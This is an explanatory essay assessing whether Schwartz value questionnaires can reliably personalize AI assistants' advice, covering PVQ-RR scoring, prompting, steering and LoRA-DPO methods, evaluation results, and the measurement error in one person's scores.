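# Whether Value Questionnaires Can Ground Personalized AI Alignment

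## Value questionnaires and the case for using them in AI assistants

A value questionnaire is a short psychological test of what a person considers important in life, such as security, achievement, tradition or the welfare of others. Psychologists have long used these tests in research, mostly to compare groups and to study how values relate to religion, politics and behaviour. Some researchers now propose giving an AI assistant the scores of its individual user to shape its advice.

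Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to take a better job at a firm four hours away. Her father lives near her and is getting frail, and she has a week to decide. The best answer depends on what she values, whatever the facts about salaries and care homes. If she cares most about her career and running her own life, she may want help with taking the job without neglecting her father. A user who cares most about looking after the people close to her may instead want to hear that turning it down is sensible.

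Most assistants respond to both users with the same trained tendencies. Developers commonly tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare candidate answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, argue that using one pattern of behaviour for everybody works well where people broadly agree on what a good answer is, as with factual questions, but badly in advice, where the model often takes a stance that does not suit the person asking.

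That complaint is somewhat overstated. A uniformly trained assistant can set out both sides or ask what matters to the user, and the user can explain it unasked. Still, even a balanced answer puts something first and leaves something out, and if the raters leaned towards careers, the user who would put her father first has more correcting to do. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

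### Values, preferences, attitudes and traits

Most current research on values follows the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) define basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. People who build assistants find values attractive because they hold across situations, and an assistant constantly faces situations it has no record of.

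A preference is much narrower than a value. It is a liking for one option over another, such as short answers over long ones or one job over another. Preferences do not correspond one to one with values. A user who prizes security might refuse a job because the firm is young, or accept it because the pay would clear her debts. Two users who both want to refuse it might have different reasons.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes attitudes from values in two ways. Values are broader than attitudes, which concern specific actions, objects or situations, and people rank their values by importance. In 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, completed a value scale and rated their agreement with the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to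 live as they wish. People who put more weight on tradition and conformity tended to agree less, and people who put more weight on universalism and hedonism tended to agree more. Here, the opinion about gay people's freedom is an attitude, and tradition is a value that may help explain it. In a proposal published by the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz complained that researchers usually measured values through sets of attitude questions about religion, politics or work, which gave them a piecemeal picture.

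Personality traits describe how a person tends to think, feel and act, whereas values describe what she thinks is worth pursuing. A disorganised person can still value achievement highly. But traits and values are sometimes related. For instance, people who value self-direction tend to score high on openness, one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality. When Schwartz and his co-workers reanalysed older data, they found that only the independence of thought part of self-direction accounted for this link, not independence of action.

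### Schwartz's circle

Earlier psychologists had mostly catalogued values, and Schwartz's main addition was an account of how values relate to one another. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) bases the theory on three requirements of human survival: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the welfare and survival of groups. Values are the goals through which people represent these requirements to themselves. Since everybody faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in all cultures to recognise the values.

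Some of these goals can be pursued through the same action, while others conflict. Seeking success for oneself often helps in gaining authority over others, so achievement and power are compatible. It can also take time and attention away from people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Placing compatible values next to each other and conflicting values far apart produces a circle with two main oppositions: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own interests) versus self-transcendence (concern for others). The table lists the ten values of the original theory and the 19 of the refined one.

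| Higher-order group | Ten original values | 19 refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring for close people; being dependable; concern for justice and equality; protecting nature; tolerance |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security; societal security; following rules; not upsetting others; tradition |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement; power over people; power through resources |
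| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Freedom of thought; freedom of action; stimulation |
| On the border between two groups | Hedonism | Hedonism; face (protecting one's public image); humility |

The number of values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour wheel, because the motives shade into one another and a researcher can divide it into four values or 19. Finer divisions can matter a good deal. Schwartz and colleagues describe research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which valuing societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict it. An assistant with a single "security" score could not distinguish a user who wants a safe neighbourhood from one who wants a strong state.

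A smaller difficulty is that studies differ on where to place face and humility, which lie on the borders between the four broad values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) counted face under conservation and humility under self-transcendence, because in most of their samples each correlated more highly with that neighbour than with the other. Chmiel and Kroplewski (2025), in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, put face under self-enhancement and humility under conservation. Anyone who gives an assistant the four broad scores therefore has to say which grouping was used to calculate them.

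The evidence for the circle comes from how ratings vary across people. Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and used multidimensional scaling, which maps values close together if their ratings rise and fall together. The 19 values came out in the order the theory predicts, which strongly supports the theory as a description of populations. People who rate tradition highly tend to give stimulation a lower priority, but a given user may rate both highly and not feel them as opposites. Schwartz (2022) says such people pursue competing values in different acts, at different times and in different settings. A decision about one job offer is a single act, though, so they still face the conflict there.

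### How the questionnaire works

The current test for the 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 items, three for each value, and never uses the word "values". Each item is one sentence about what is important to an imaginary person, such as enjoying herself or not annoying people. The three achievement items are about having ambitions, being successful and having others recognise what she achieves.

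Respondents rate how much the described person is like them on a six-point scale, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like ..."). Only the two lowest options deny a likeness, and the other four express increasing degrees of it. People tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so their ratings crowd into the upper part of the scale. Four of the six options lie there to separate them. In Schwartz's first instrument, people rated abstract terms as guiding principles in their lives, which worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling. The questionnaire uses the indirect format because comparing oneself with somebody else is easier. According to Schwartz's overview of the instruments, 90% of respondents finish the PVQ-RR in four to eight minutes.

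Scoring takes two steps. Suppose that Maya, an invented user, is the person with the job offer. For each value, average her three ratings to get a raw score. Then average all 57 ratings and subtract that figure from each raw score, which gives the centred score:

centred score = (sum of the three ratings ÷ 3) − (sum of all 57 ratings ÷ 57)

Maya's 57 ratings add up to 247, so her overall average is 4.33. Six of her 19 values look like this:

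| Value | Maya's ratings | Raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for close people | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | +1.33 |
| Freedom of action | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +0.67 |
| Personal security | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +0.33 |
| Achievement | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 0.00 |
| Stimulation | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | −1.00 |
| Power through resources | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | −2.00 |

Lena, another invented respondent, gives achievement the same three ratings as Maya but generally rates the other items lower, so her 57 ratings add up to 209 and average 3.67. Her centred achievement score is +0.67. Achievement is therefore a priority for Lena but middling for Maya, even though they rated it identically.

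*Parent-child proximity and personality*, which used an earlier 57-item version, gives the two usual reasons for centring. Some people give higher ratings overall than others, and a value's importance should be judged relative to the person's other values. The second reason fits the advice case closely, because the assistant needs to know which values Maya would sacrifice for others.

A drawback of centring is that the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything. A person who cares intensely about all 19 values can end up with the same profile as someone who is lukewarm about all of them. Some researchers object to centring, so *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* also reports tests on uncentred scores. The official manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), lists some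 analyses that should use centred scores and others that should not.

A centred score is also easy to misread, because it compares a value with the person's other values rather than with other people's scores. In the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, the median group average was −1.33 for power through resources and −0.11 for stimulation. Maya's −2.00 on power is therefore less unusual than it looks, and her −1.00 on stimulation is more distinctive. An assistant that checked only whether a score was above or below zero would treat most of its users as indifferent to wealth. They are, relative to their other values, but the assistant would learn little about any one of them.

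Two other instruments often come up in work on AI and human values. The World Values Survey has polled people in many countries since 1981 about family, religion, work and politics, chiefly to compare societies and follow them over time. It has included an 11-item version of the PVQ, but *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains that this version has only one item for each value and two for universalism, which gives little information about any one person. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks which considerations matter when a person judges right and wrong. Its original version scores care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Because it covers only moral judgement, it reveals little about how much a user wants adventure or a quiet life. Schwartz's model is also more common in cross-cultural research. *Understanding and assessing personality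 across cultures*, a 2026 review, found 34 articles that used it and ten on moral foundations.

### The case for questionnaires

The best argument for questionnaires is that an assistant's other sources of information about a user are limited. It could go by age, gender and politics, but people of the same age and party want different things, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that this approach leads to stereotypes. It could learn from past conversations, but those show what a user wanted on particular occasions, mostly for particular tasks. A user who has only ever asked for help with spreadsheets has given the assistant no evidence of how she weighs her father against her career. A value profile would cover that case from the first day, because values are by definition goals that a person holds across situations. An eight-minute questionnaire would then inform advice on jobs, money, marriage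 and quarrels with neighbours, including problems nobody anticipated when the user took it.

Value scores are backed by a theory, unlike a list of stated likes. Each value has a written definition, so a language model can judge whether a request touches on it. The circle also indicates likely trade-offs, so an answer that strongly favours stimulation probably gives less weight to security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite the definitions and the trade-offs as reasons for choosing Schwartz's framework, along with its validated questionnaire. They add that their method would work with any value system whose terms are defined well enough.

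Questionnaires also give users more insight into and control over what an assistant records about their values. An assistant that infers values from chat logs may do so without the user's knowledge, and it may store the result as a string of numbers that nobody can read. A user knows when she is taking a questionnaire and can decline. She can also read the result, such as "caring for close people high, stimulation low", and say that it is wrong. However, the PVQ measures values without naming them, which is good research technique but means that the user can't give informed consent unless the provider explains what her answers will be used for.

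### What has to hold

All of this makes questionnaires a serious candidate. Whether they can ground personalized alignment depends on several links between a user's answers and the assistant's advice, each of which could fail independently.

An assistant needs precise scores for the individual user. Averages over thousands of respondents can be accurate even when the individual scores are rough, but Maya's assistant has only Maya's answers. If she had chosen 5 instead of 4 on a single achievement item, achievement would have tied with personal security.

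Scores also have to be comparable across groups. If an item means one thing to respondents in Manila and another to respondents in Warsaw, it lacks measurement invariance, and a rule that turns scores into advice will serve one group worse than the other. Scores must also be stable enough to use later. Maya may fill in the test in January and ask about the job in November, after her father has had a fall that may have changed her priorities.

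The scores must also be relevant to what people do and to what they want from a particular request. The promise of transfer depends on this. Schwartz writes that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and he suggests that researchers who want to measure values at work or in the family reword the instructions. Maya's achievement score is exactly average for her life as a whole, but she may well put achievement first at work, and her question is about both work and family.

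The last link is normative authority, a reason why the assistant ought to follow an accurate profile. Precise measurement cannot provide that reason. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stress that the values in Schwartz's theory are descriptive, with none good or bad in itself. They want the priorities in an answer to reflect the user's profile, whether or not the answer matches what the user would decide. But Maya might think she gives in to her family too easily and want advice that counters that tendency. Her father's interests also matter, and they matter just as much if her score for caring is low.

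How strong these links must be depends on how the assistant uses the scores. To *ground* its behaviour, the scores would have to settle what it should do. For example, the assistant would recommend staying because the profile ranks caring above achievement. Every link would then have to hold well, because a failure in any one of them breaks the inference. If the scores only *inform* the assistant, they are one piece of evidence alongside the user's own words, her circumstances and her earlier requests, and the assistant can give them little weight or set them aside when she says something different. A profile that is only somewhat better than a guess could still help in that role, for instance by prompting the assistant to ask Maya about her father before it discusses the salary. The same profile would be a poor basis for deciding which option to recommend, particularly if Maya never learns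 that the recommendation rested on it.

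## How a value profile is turned into an assistant's answer

An assistant needs some procedure for turning a profile's 19 numbers into a few sentences of advice about a particular problem, whether the profile grounds that advice or only informs it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have built a procedure that goes from a completed PVQ-RR to a recommendation. They also tested its parts separately, so it is fairly clear which parts matter.

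### Choosing which values to act on

The system begins with the user's 19 centred scores. Most of them have no bearing on any given request. A question about reporting a colleague's false expenses raises rule-following and loyalty, and has little to do with protecting nature. So before answering, the system sends the request to a language model that Poole and Jahanbakhsh prompted to work as a classifier. For each value, the classifier returns a relevance score of 1 if the request clearly raises it, 0.5 if the link is partial and 0 if there is none. If all 19 come back as 0, as they should for a factual question, the assistant answers in the ordinary way. Otherwise the system multiplies the user's centred score *u* by the relevance *r*,

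s = u × r

and keeps the two values with the highest products as its targets.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave her family's business and start her own. For brevity, this example uses only three of the ten original values.

| Value | Centred score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Self-direction | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Benevolence | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

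Tradition and self-direction become the targets. The classifier rated benevolence central to the question and tradition only half relevant, but benevolence drops out because this user cares so much more about tradition. With three items per value, one extra point on a single benevolence item would have put benevolence first, so errors in the scores can change the advice.

This rule gives no weight to a value with an average score, however relevant the value is to the question, because its centred score is zero. Maya's centred achievement score is 0.00, so although she is asking about a better job, the system would ignore achievement and probably target caring for close people (+1.33) and freedom of action (+0.67). Those targets may well suit her, but her raw score of 4.33 suggests that she also cares about achievement.

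The formula also sets no minimum that a value must reach to count as a priority. If a request raised only stimulation and power through resources, both of which Maya ranks well below her average, the system would still treat them as her priorities because they would have the highest products among the relevant values.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh target at most two values at a time. One of their methods alters the model's internal layers, and with more than two values the effects tended to dilute one another and the text became less stable. They kept the same limit for prompting to make the comparison fair, though a prompt could easily include more values.

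### Prompts, steering vectors and adapters

Prompting is the simplest way to use the targets. The system writes the two values and their definitions into the model's instructions and tells the model that the user strongly values them. It may also list one or two relevant values on which the user scored below zero, and tell the model to give these less weight. The instructions also forbid the model to name the target values in its reply, so the reply doesn't tell the user which values shaped it. This matters if somebody uses the same method to persuade her of something.

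Activation steering works inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the direction that corresponds to tradition, say, Poole and Jahanbakhsh took pairs of short replies to the same dilemma, one expressing tradition strongly and the other not. They had about 137 such pairs for each value. They ran the model on both replies, recorded the activations, and used principal component analysis to extract the main direction in which the two sets differed. That direction is the steering vector. While the model writes its answer, the system adds the vectors for both targets to the activations in a band of middle and later layers:

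new activation = old activation + strength × (vector for target 1 + vector for target 2)

The model's weights stay as they were, so the system can switch vectors from one request to the next.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering vector had the intended effect on some inputs and a weaker, absent or reversed effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that a vector tends to work better when the pairs of positive and negative examples used to build it all differ in roughly the same direction, and when the two kinds of example form clearly separate clusters.

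The selection rule can also pick two values that conflict, as it did with tradition and self-direction. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when models were steered towards two values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle at once, they tended to favour one at the expense of the other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh concede that opposing vectors may partly cancel out in their system.

Their remaining method, LoRA-DPO, involves training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making one answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Developers normally use it to teach a model which answers people prefer, but here the favoured answer is the one that expresses the target value. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires by freezing the original weights and training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to them. Poole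 and Jahanbakhsh trained 19 adapters, one for each value. They first trained on the short replies, but the resulting answers were too brief to deal with the trade-offs, so they had GPT-4o expand the replies into full advice.

The vectors and adapters are the same for every user, and the profile only determines which ones the system uses, so none of these methods fits a model to an individual. Once a value is selected as a target, the size of its score has no further effect. A user at +0.4 on self-direction gets the same push as a user at +1.4.

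### What the tests found

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 first-person dilemmas, each a conflict between two values from different parts of the circle. They used most of these to make the vectors and adapters and kept 132 for the final test. Real requests may be less clear-cut. They found a tension in 25% of WildChat advice requests (23 of 92).

From 959 US respondents, Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 whose value profiles differed from one another as much as possible. Each of the 19 values was the top priority for eight of them. The researchers then used each personalization method to answer every test dilemma for every profile, generating 20,064 answers in all. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

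All versions of the assistant, including the unpersonalized one, had to take a clear side in two to four sentences and could not call the options equally good. This rules out much of what a sensible general assistant might do for Maya, such as setting out both sides or asking about her father. The experiment compares ways of using a value profile to influence the assistant's verdict, but it does not test whether such a verdict is better than asking a good question.

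Poole and Jahanbakhsh used GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly each answer reflected each of the 19 values, on a scale of 1 to 6. They then compared the order of the values relevant to the dilemma in the answer with their order in the user's profile, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Separately, they used GPT-4o to rate how well the reasons in each answer supported its recommendation, on a five-point scale.

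| What the model received | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| LoRA-DPO alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
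| Selected values in the prompt, plus LoRA-DPO | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference. This is weaker support for questionnaires than it seems, because the model's answers were scored against the value profile itself. A model that has seen part of that profile should do better than one that has seen the user's age and party. The result does show that a model can use the profile, and that demographics are a very poor substitute for it.

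The 0.131 at the top of the table probably understates how well a default answer would suit ordinary users. An assistant that knows nothing about its users can match their priorities only to the extent that they share them, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose these 152 people for their differences. Ordinary users resemble one another more, so personalization would probably add less for them.

More surprisingly, two selected values did better than the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that a model needs focus more than information. But when they removed the instruction to play down the user's low priorities in a smaller follow-up run, the correlation for selected values fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as for the full profile. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from telling the model explicitly which relevant values to play down. For example, telling it only that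 Maya cares about her family may help less than also telling it that she would give up excitement for them.

Training on top of value selection helped a lot on one model but only modestly on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Selected values in the prompt reached 0.541 on Qwen3-8B without training, and LoRA-DPO raised this to 0.593. Poole and Jahanbakhsh could test only prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because the other methods need access to a model's internals. Selected values reached 0.354 there, against 0.214 for the full profile and 0.064 for no personalization. The advantage of selecting values therefore held on all three models.

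Stronger personalization generally came with weaker reasoning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that steering studies have mostly measured harmfulness and refusals and rarely checked whether the text still makes sense, so the logic scores are useful here. One printed example illustrates what a low score can mean. A user who prizes achievement and self-direction has won a funded six-month residency, but elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on her. The unpersonalized model recommended staying, and all the value-based versions recommended going. The version with both steering and prompting argued for going by warning that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to make something important, which confuses the two options.

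Human readers were more lenient. When 52 people scored a sample of the answers for logic, they gave the unpersonalized ones 4.10 on average, those with selected values 4.04, and those with LoRA-DPO added 3.88, so the true loss may be small. But two readers of the same answer barely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the automatic judge agreed with the readers only slightly better, at 0.21.

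### Users who prize power or achievement

With the strongest method, the correlation varied with the user's top value. It was 0.61 for people who put protecting nature first, 0.43 for achievement and 0.41 for power over people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that the model's training has made it caring and cautious, so it expresses some priorities more readily than others.

The scores without personalization support them, at least for power. The model scored 0.24 for the nature group and −0.04 for the power group, so its default advice leaned very slightly against what the power group wanted. Personalization helped the power group more than the nature group (a gain of 0.45, against 0.37) but did not close the gap. The achievement group gained least, at 0.32. An assistant built this way would therefore match the values of a devoted environmentalist more closely than those of an ambitious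 manager, even if both had answered the questionnaire with equal care.

The automatic judge may have a similar leaning. Under prompting alone, it gave lower logic scores to answers that targeted personal goals such as achievement (3.68) than to those that targeted social goals (3.86). Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it was marking answers down for their values rather than their reasoning, although it was instructed to ignore an answer's stance.

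### Can anyone tell which values a text expresses?

All the correlations above depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. An answer could score well by echoing the wording of Schwartz's definitions, because both the prompts and the rater draw on them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told the rater to ignore mere mentions of a value, and they checked its ratings against those of 51 people. Each person read ten answers, five unpersonalized and five written with selected values in the prompt, and rated six values per answer on the same six-point scale.

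Readers rated the targeted values slightly higher in the personalized answers than in the unpersonalized ones, with averages of 4.62 and 4.44, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of the other values stayed the same, as intended. Readers also gave about 3.2 to values that the classifier had labeled irrelevant, which suggests that people find traces of most values in most advice. Readers did not rate answers produced with LoRA-DPO or activation steering, whose effects may be easier to see.

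Across all these ratings, the readers' scores and the automatic rater's correlated at 0.48. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but the automatic scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in the readers' scores.

A better rater might not solve this, because people disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate the values in posts from X, after training them and excluding those who failed a test. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for justice and equality and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. On average, two readers' ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of 0.20. Epstein and colleagues consider this measure very strict, because most values are absent from most posts and a small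 difference in ratings can change the order. The 0.20 is not directly comparable with the 0.48, which comes from longer texts and a different calculation.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o agreed with individual readers even less than the readers agreed with one another, at 0.165. Fine-tuning it on posts that people had rated similarly raised agreement to 0.294. Including each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334.

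Poole and Jahanbakhsh defend automatic rating by arguing that models come closer to the human consensus than a typical individual does. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, where GPT-4o's ratings of posts were off the average human rating by 0.95 points and individual raters were off by 1.07. But a model can be close to the average of several readers' ratings and still miss what one of them sees in a post.

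The user's reading of a personalized assistant's answer matters most, and her own values may affect which values she sees in it. Epstein and colleagues found that for eight of the 19 values, how much people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. The eight include achievement and both kinds of power, which are among the values the Llama model had most trouble matching. An answer that GPT-4o-mini rates as strongly expressing ambition may not look that way to an ambitious user.

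### Asking the people behind the profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately did not check the answers by showing them to users and asking which they preferred. They argue that when users judge whether an answer reflects their values, other qualities that personalization may change also affect their judgement. For example, a user might like an answer because it is warmer or more confident.

Leaving preference out is a reasonable way to isolate one effect, but it means 0.522 measures how well the answers match a questionnaire. Nobody has shown that the people who filled it in would be better off with those answers. Even the readers in the checks were told to disregard whether they agreed with the advice.

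A few other studies have shown people output shaped by their own value scores. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 141 people the 57-item questionnaire and re-ranked posts from their X feeds by one of their top values at a time. Participants then saw the new feed beside the platform's usual one, without labels, and chose which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised caring easily (89.7%) but did no better than guessing for the value of not upsetting others (47.1%).

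In a second experiment, people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one value, but only 61.5% if they had changed several, which is a concern for any system that targets two values at once. The weights they chose had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire scores, so what people say they value only loosely matches what they want to see more of in a feed.

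*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing an assistant. Its 20 participants completed the PVQ-RR and chatted with a bot for about a month. Each then read four unlabelled answers to questions such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each was "like me". One answer came from a model given the person's questionnaire scores, one from a model given the chat logs, one from a random persona and one from a persona built to be the person's opposite. Converted to percentages, the ratings averaged 73% for the questionnaire, 77% for the chats, 51% for the random persona and 35% for the opposite.

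People recognised themselves in answers based on just 19 numbers nearly as well as in answers based on a month of conversation. This is the most encouraging result for questionnaires so far, though it comes from 20 people in their twenties whom the researchers found through their own networks. Some of them found the questionnaire-based answers vague. The study also compared those answers with a random persona's, not with an ordinary assistant's. And it asked the model to impersonate people, whereas Maya may not want advice that sounds like her.

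In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested advice. They gave 121 people the shorter PVQ-21 and eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. For each person, they identified the higher-scoring of the two values and the option it seemed to favour, then built three AI advisers. The first recommended that option and argued from that value. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third used the person's higher-scoring value to argue for the opposite option. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the extra money would help her look after her children.

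Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that gave the same reasons as they did but recommended the opposite (40% of choices). The adviser that matched both their reasons and their recommendation got 31%, hardly more than the one whose reasons they didn't share (29%). The preference for the adviser that recommended the opposite disappeared when participants chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing its answers first. In those tasks, they chose "none" 12% of the time when consulting an adviser and 38% of the time when letting one act on their behalf.

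Park and colleagues suggest that the 40% may reflect people valuing an alternative that starts from what they care about. But they inferred what participants would have decided from the scores instead of asking them, and they acknowledge that the scores may not match the decisions people would make. Some participants may therefore have favoured the supposedly opposite option all along, so that the contrary adviser was agreeing with them.

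Both readings are awkward for a system that scores answers by the values they express. One parent could be told "take the promotion, for the children's sake" and another "stay at home, for the children's sake", and both answers could get the same high rank correlation even though the advice is opposite.

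## How precise one person's scores are

Poole and Jahanbakhsh treated every user's value profile as correct in their tests. They discuss several limits of their system, including its invented dilemmas and a classifier that judges relevance the same way for everybody, but they don't discuss error in the questionnaire scores. Their design could not have exposed this error because they used the same profile to choose the target values and to grade the answers. If a user's tradition score was too high by chance, an answer that stressed tradition still got a good mark.

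Chance events often affect a person's answers. Maya might hesitate between 4 and 5 on the item about being successful, and tick 5 because she has had a good week at work. The effects of good and bad weeks roughly cancel out in an average over a thousand people, but not in one person's profile.

### The standard error of measurement

Classical test theory, the traditional account of psychological measurement, splits each score into two parts:

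observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average Maya would get if she took the test endlessly and never remembered her earlier answers. The theory treats the error as random, as likely to raise a score as to lower it. A scale's reliability is the share of the variance in people's observed scores that comes from differences in their true scores, so with a reliability of 0.7, the other 30% of the variance is error. *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, derives from this the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a person's observed score and her true score:

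standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores differ between people. For a value with an SD of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is 0.8 × √0.3, or 0.44 points. A true score has roughly a 95% chance of lying within two standard errors of the observed one. Maya's raw achievement score is 4.33, so her true score could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 5.2. In the average of 1,000 people's scores, the same random error shrinks to 0.44 ÷ √1,000, or 0.014 points.

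An assistant mostly has to determine which of two values matters more to the user, and the difference between two scores includes the errors in both. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.44 × √2, or 0.62. The difference must then be at least 1.96 × 0.62, about 1.2 points, to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% confidence level. Centring doesn't change the difference, because it subtracts the same number from both scores.

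The system may well have chosen the wrong targets for the user who asked about leaving her family's business. It made self-direction (0.4) a target and dropped benevolence (0.3). Under a flat prior, which treats every true gap as equally likely before anyone sees the scores, a gap of 0.1 puts the two values in the wrong order about 44% of the time. If tradition's score has the same standard error, the system picks the right two targets out of the three only about 45% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. The example used simplified numbers. Real three-item scores move in steps of a third of a point, so the smallest gap between unequal scores is 0.33, and at that gap the order is still wrong about 30% of the time.

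Maya's profile is more informative at its extremes. Caring for close people scores 1.33 points above achievement, a gap larger than the band, and more than three points above power through resources, so an assistant can be fairly confident about both differences. It should be less sure that she puts caring above freedom of action, because a gap of 0.67 gives the wrong order about 14% of the time. It has little reason to believe that personal security outranks achievement, since they are one tick apart.

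These percentages depend on the assumptions. If a cheerful mood raises two ratings together, the gap between them is more trustworthy than calculated. The spread of scores also varies from value to value. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, raw scores for self-direction and benevolence had standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.61 and reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.77. With those figures, a gap of about 0.8 would fall outside the band, but two values only 0.1 apart would still be in the wrong order about 41% of the time.

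A high reliability coefficient doesn't mean that one person's score is precise. In the same data, tradition had a reliability of 0.84 and achievement only 0.50, yet their standard errors were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.54 points. People differed so much on tradition (an SD of 1.30) that the scale easily separated traditional people from untraditional ones despite the error.

### How reliable the 19 scales are

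Most published figures are Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly the items for one value correlate across respondents. Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average alpha of 0.70 for the 19 three-item scales in their 49 cultural groups, the same figure as in the worked example. Some scales had much lower alphas. The table shows what different reliabilities would mean for one person's scores, assuming an SD of 0.8 and two values measured equally well.

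| Scale or standard | Reliability | Standard error | Gap needed between two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Personal security | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Average of the 19 scales | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Usual minimum for decisions about individuals | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Preferred for important decisions about individuals | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

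The last two rows are based on advice from the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, which *Reliability* summarises. They consider a reliability of about 0.70 enough for early research on groups, because moderate noise only weakens the correlations. They ask for much higher reliability when a small difference in scores could change what happens to a person.

Figures from other samples are similar. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports PVQ-RR results from 9,590 people, with alphas from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for protecting nature and an average of 0.69. For some values, alpha varied with age. Personal security had an alpha of 0.59 among people in their twenties and 0.81 among people in their forties. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, alphas ranged from 0.59 to 0.87, again with humility lowest and nature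 highest. Schwartz and Cieciuch used a lenient threshold of 0.60, which 18 of the 19 scales passed in Germany and the United Kingdom but only 12 passed in the Philippines.

None of these scales reaches 0.90, Nunnally and Bernstein's standard for decisions that a person has to live with. Maya can ignore advice, so how much this matters depends on what the assistant does with her score. If it uses her profile to decide what to ask her first, 0.70 is enough. If it picks a side because of a third of a point, without telling her, that is much closer to the kind of decision the standard is meant for.

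### Would she give the same answers next week?

Cronbach's alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it can't detect a temporary influence that affects all three items at once. If Maya fills in the questionnaire an hour after a quarrel with her father, she may rate all three items about caring for close people lower than usual. Her answers would still agree with one another, and that agreement counts as reliability in alpha, so only a second sitting would show that her score had changed.

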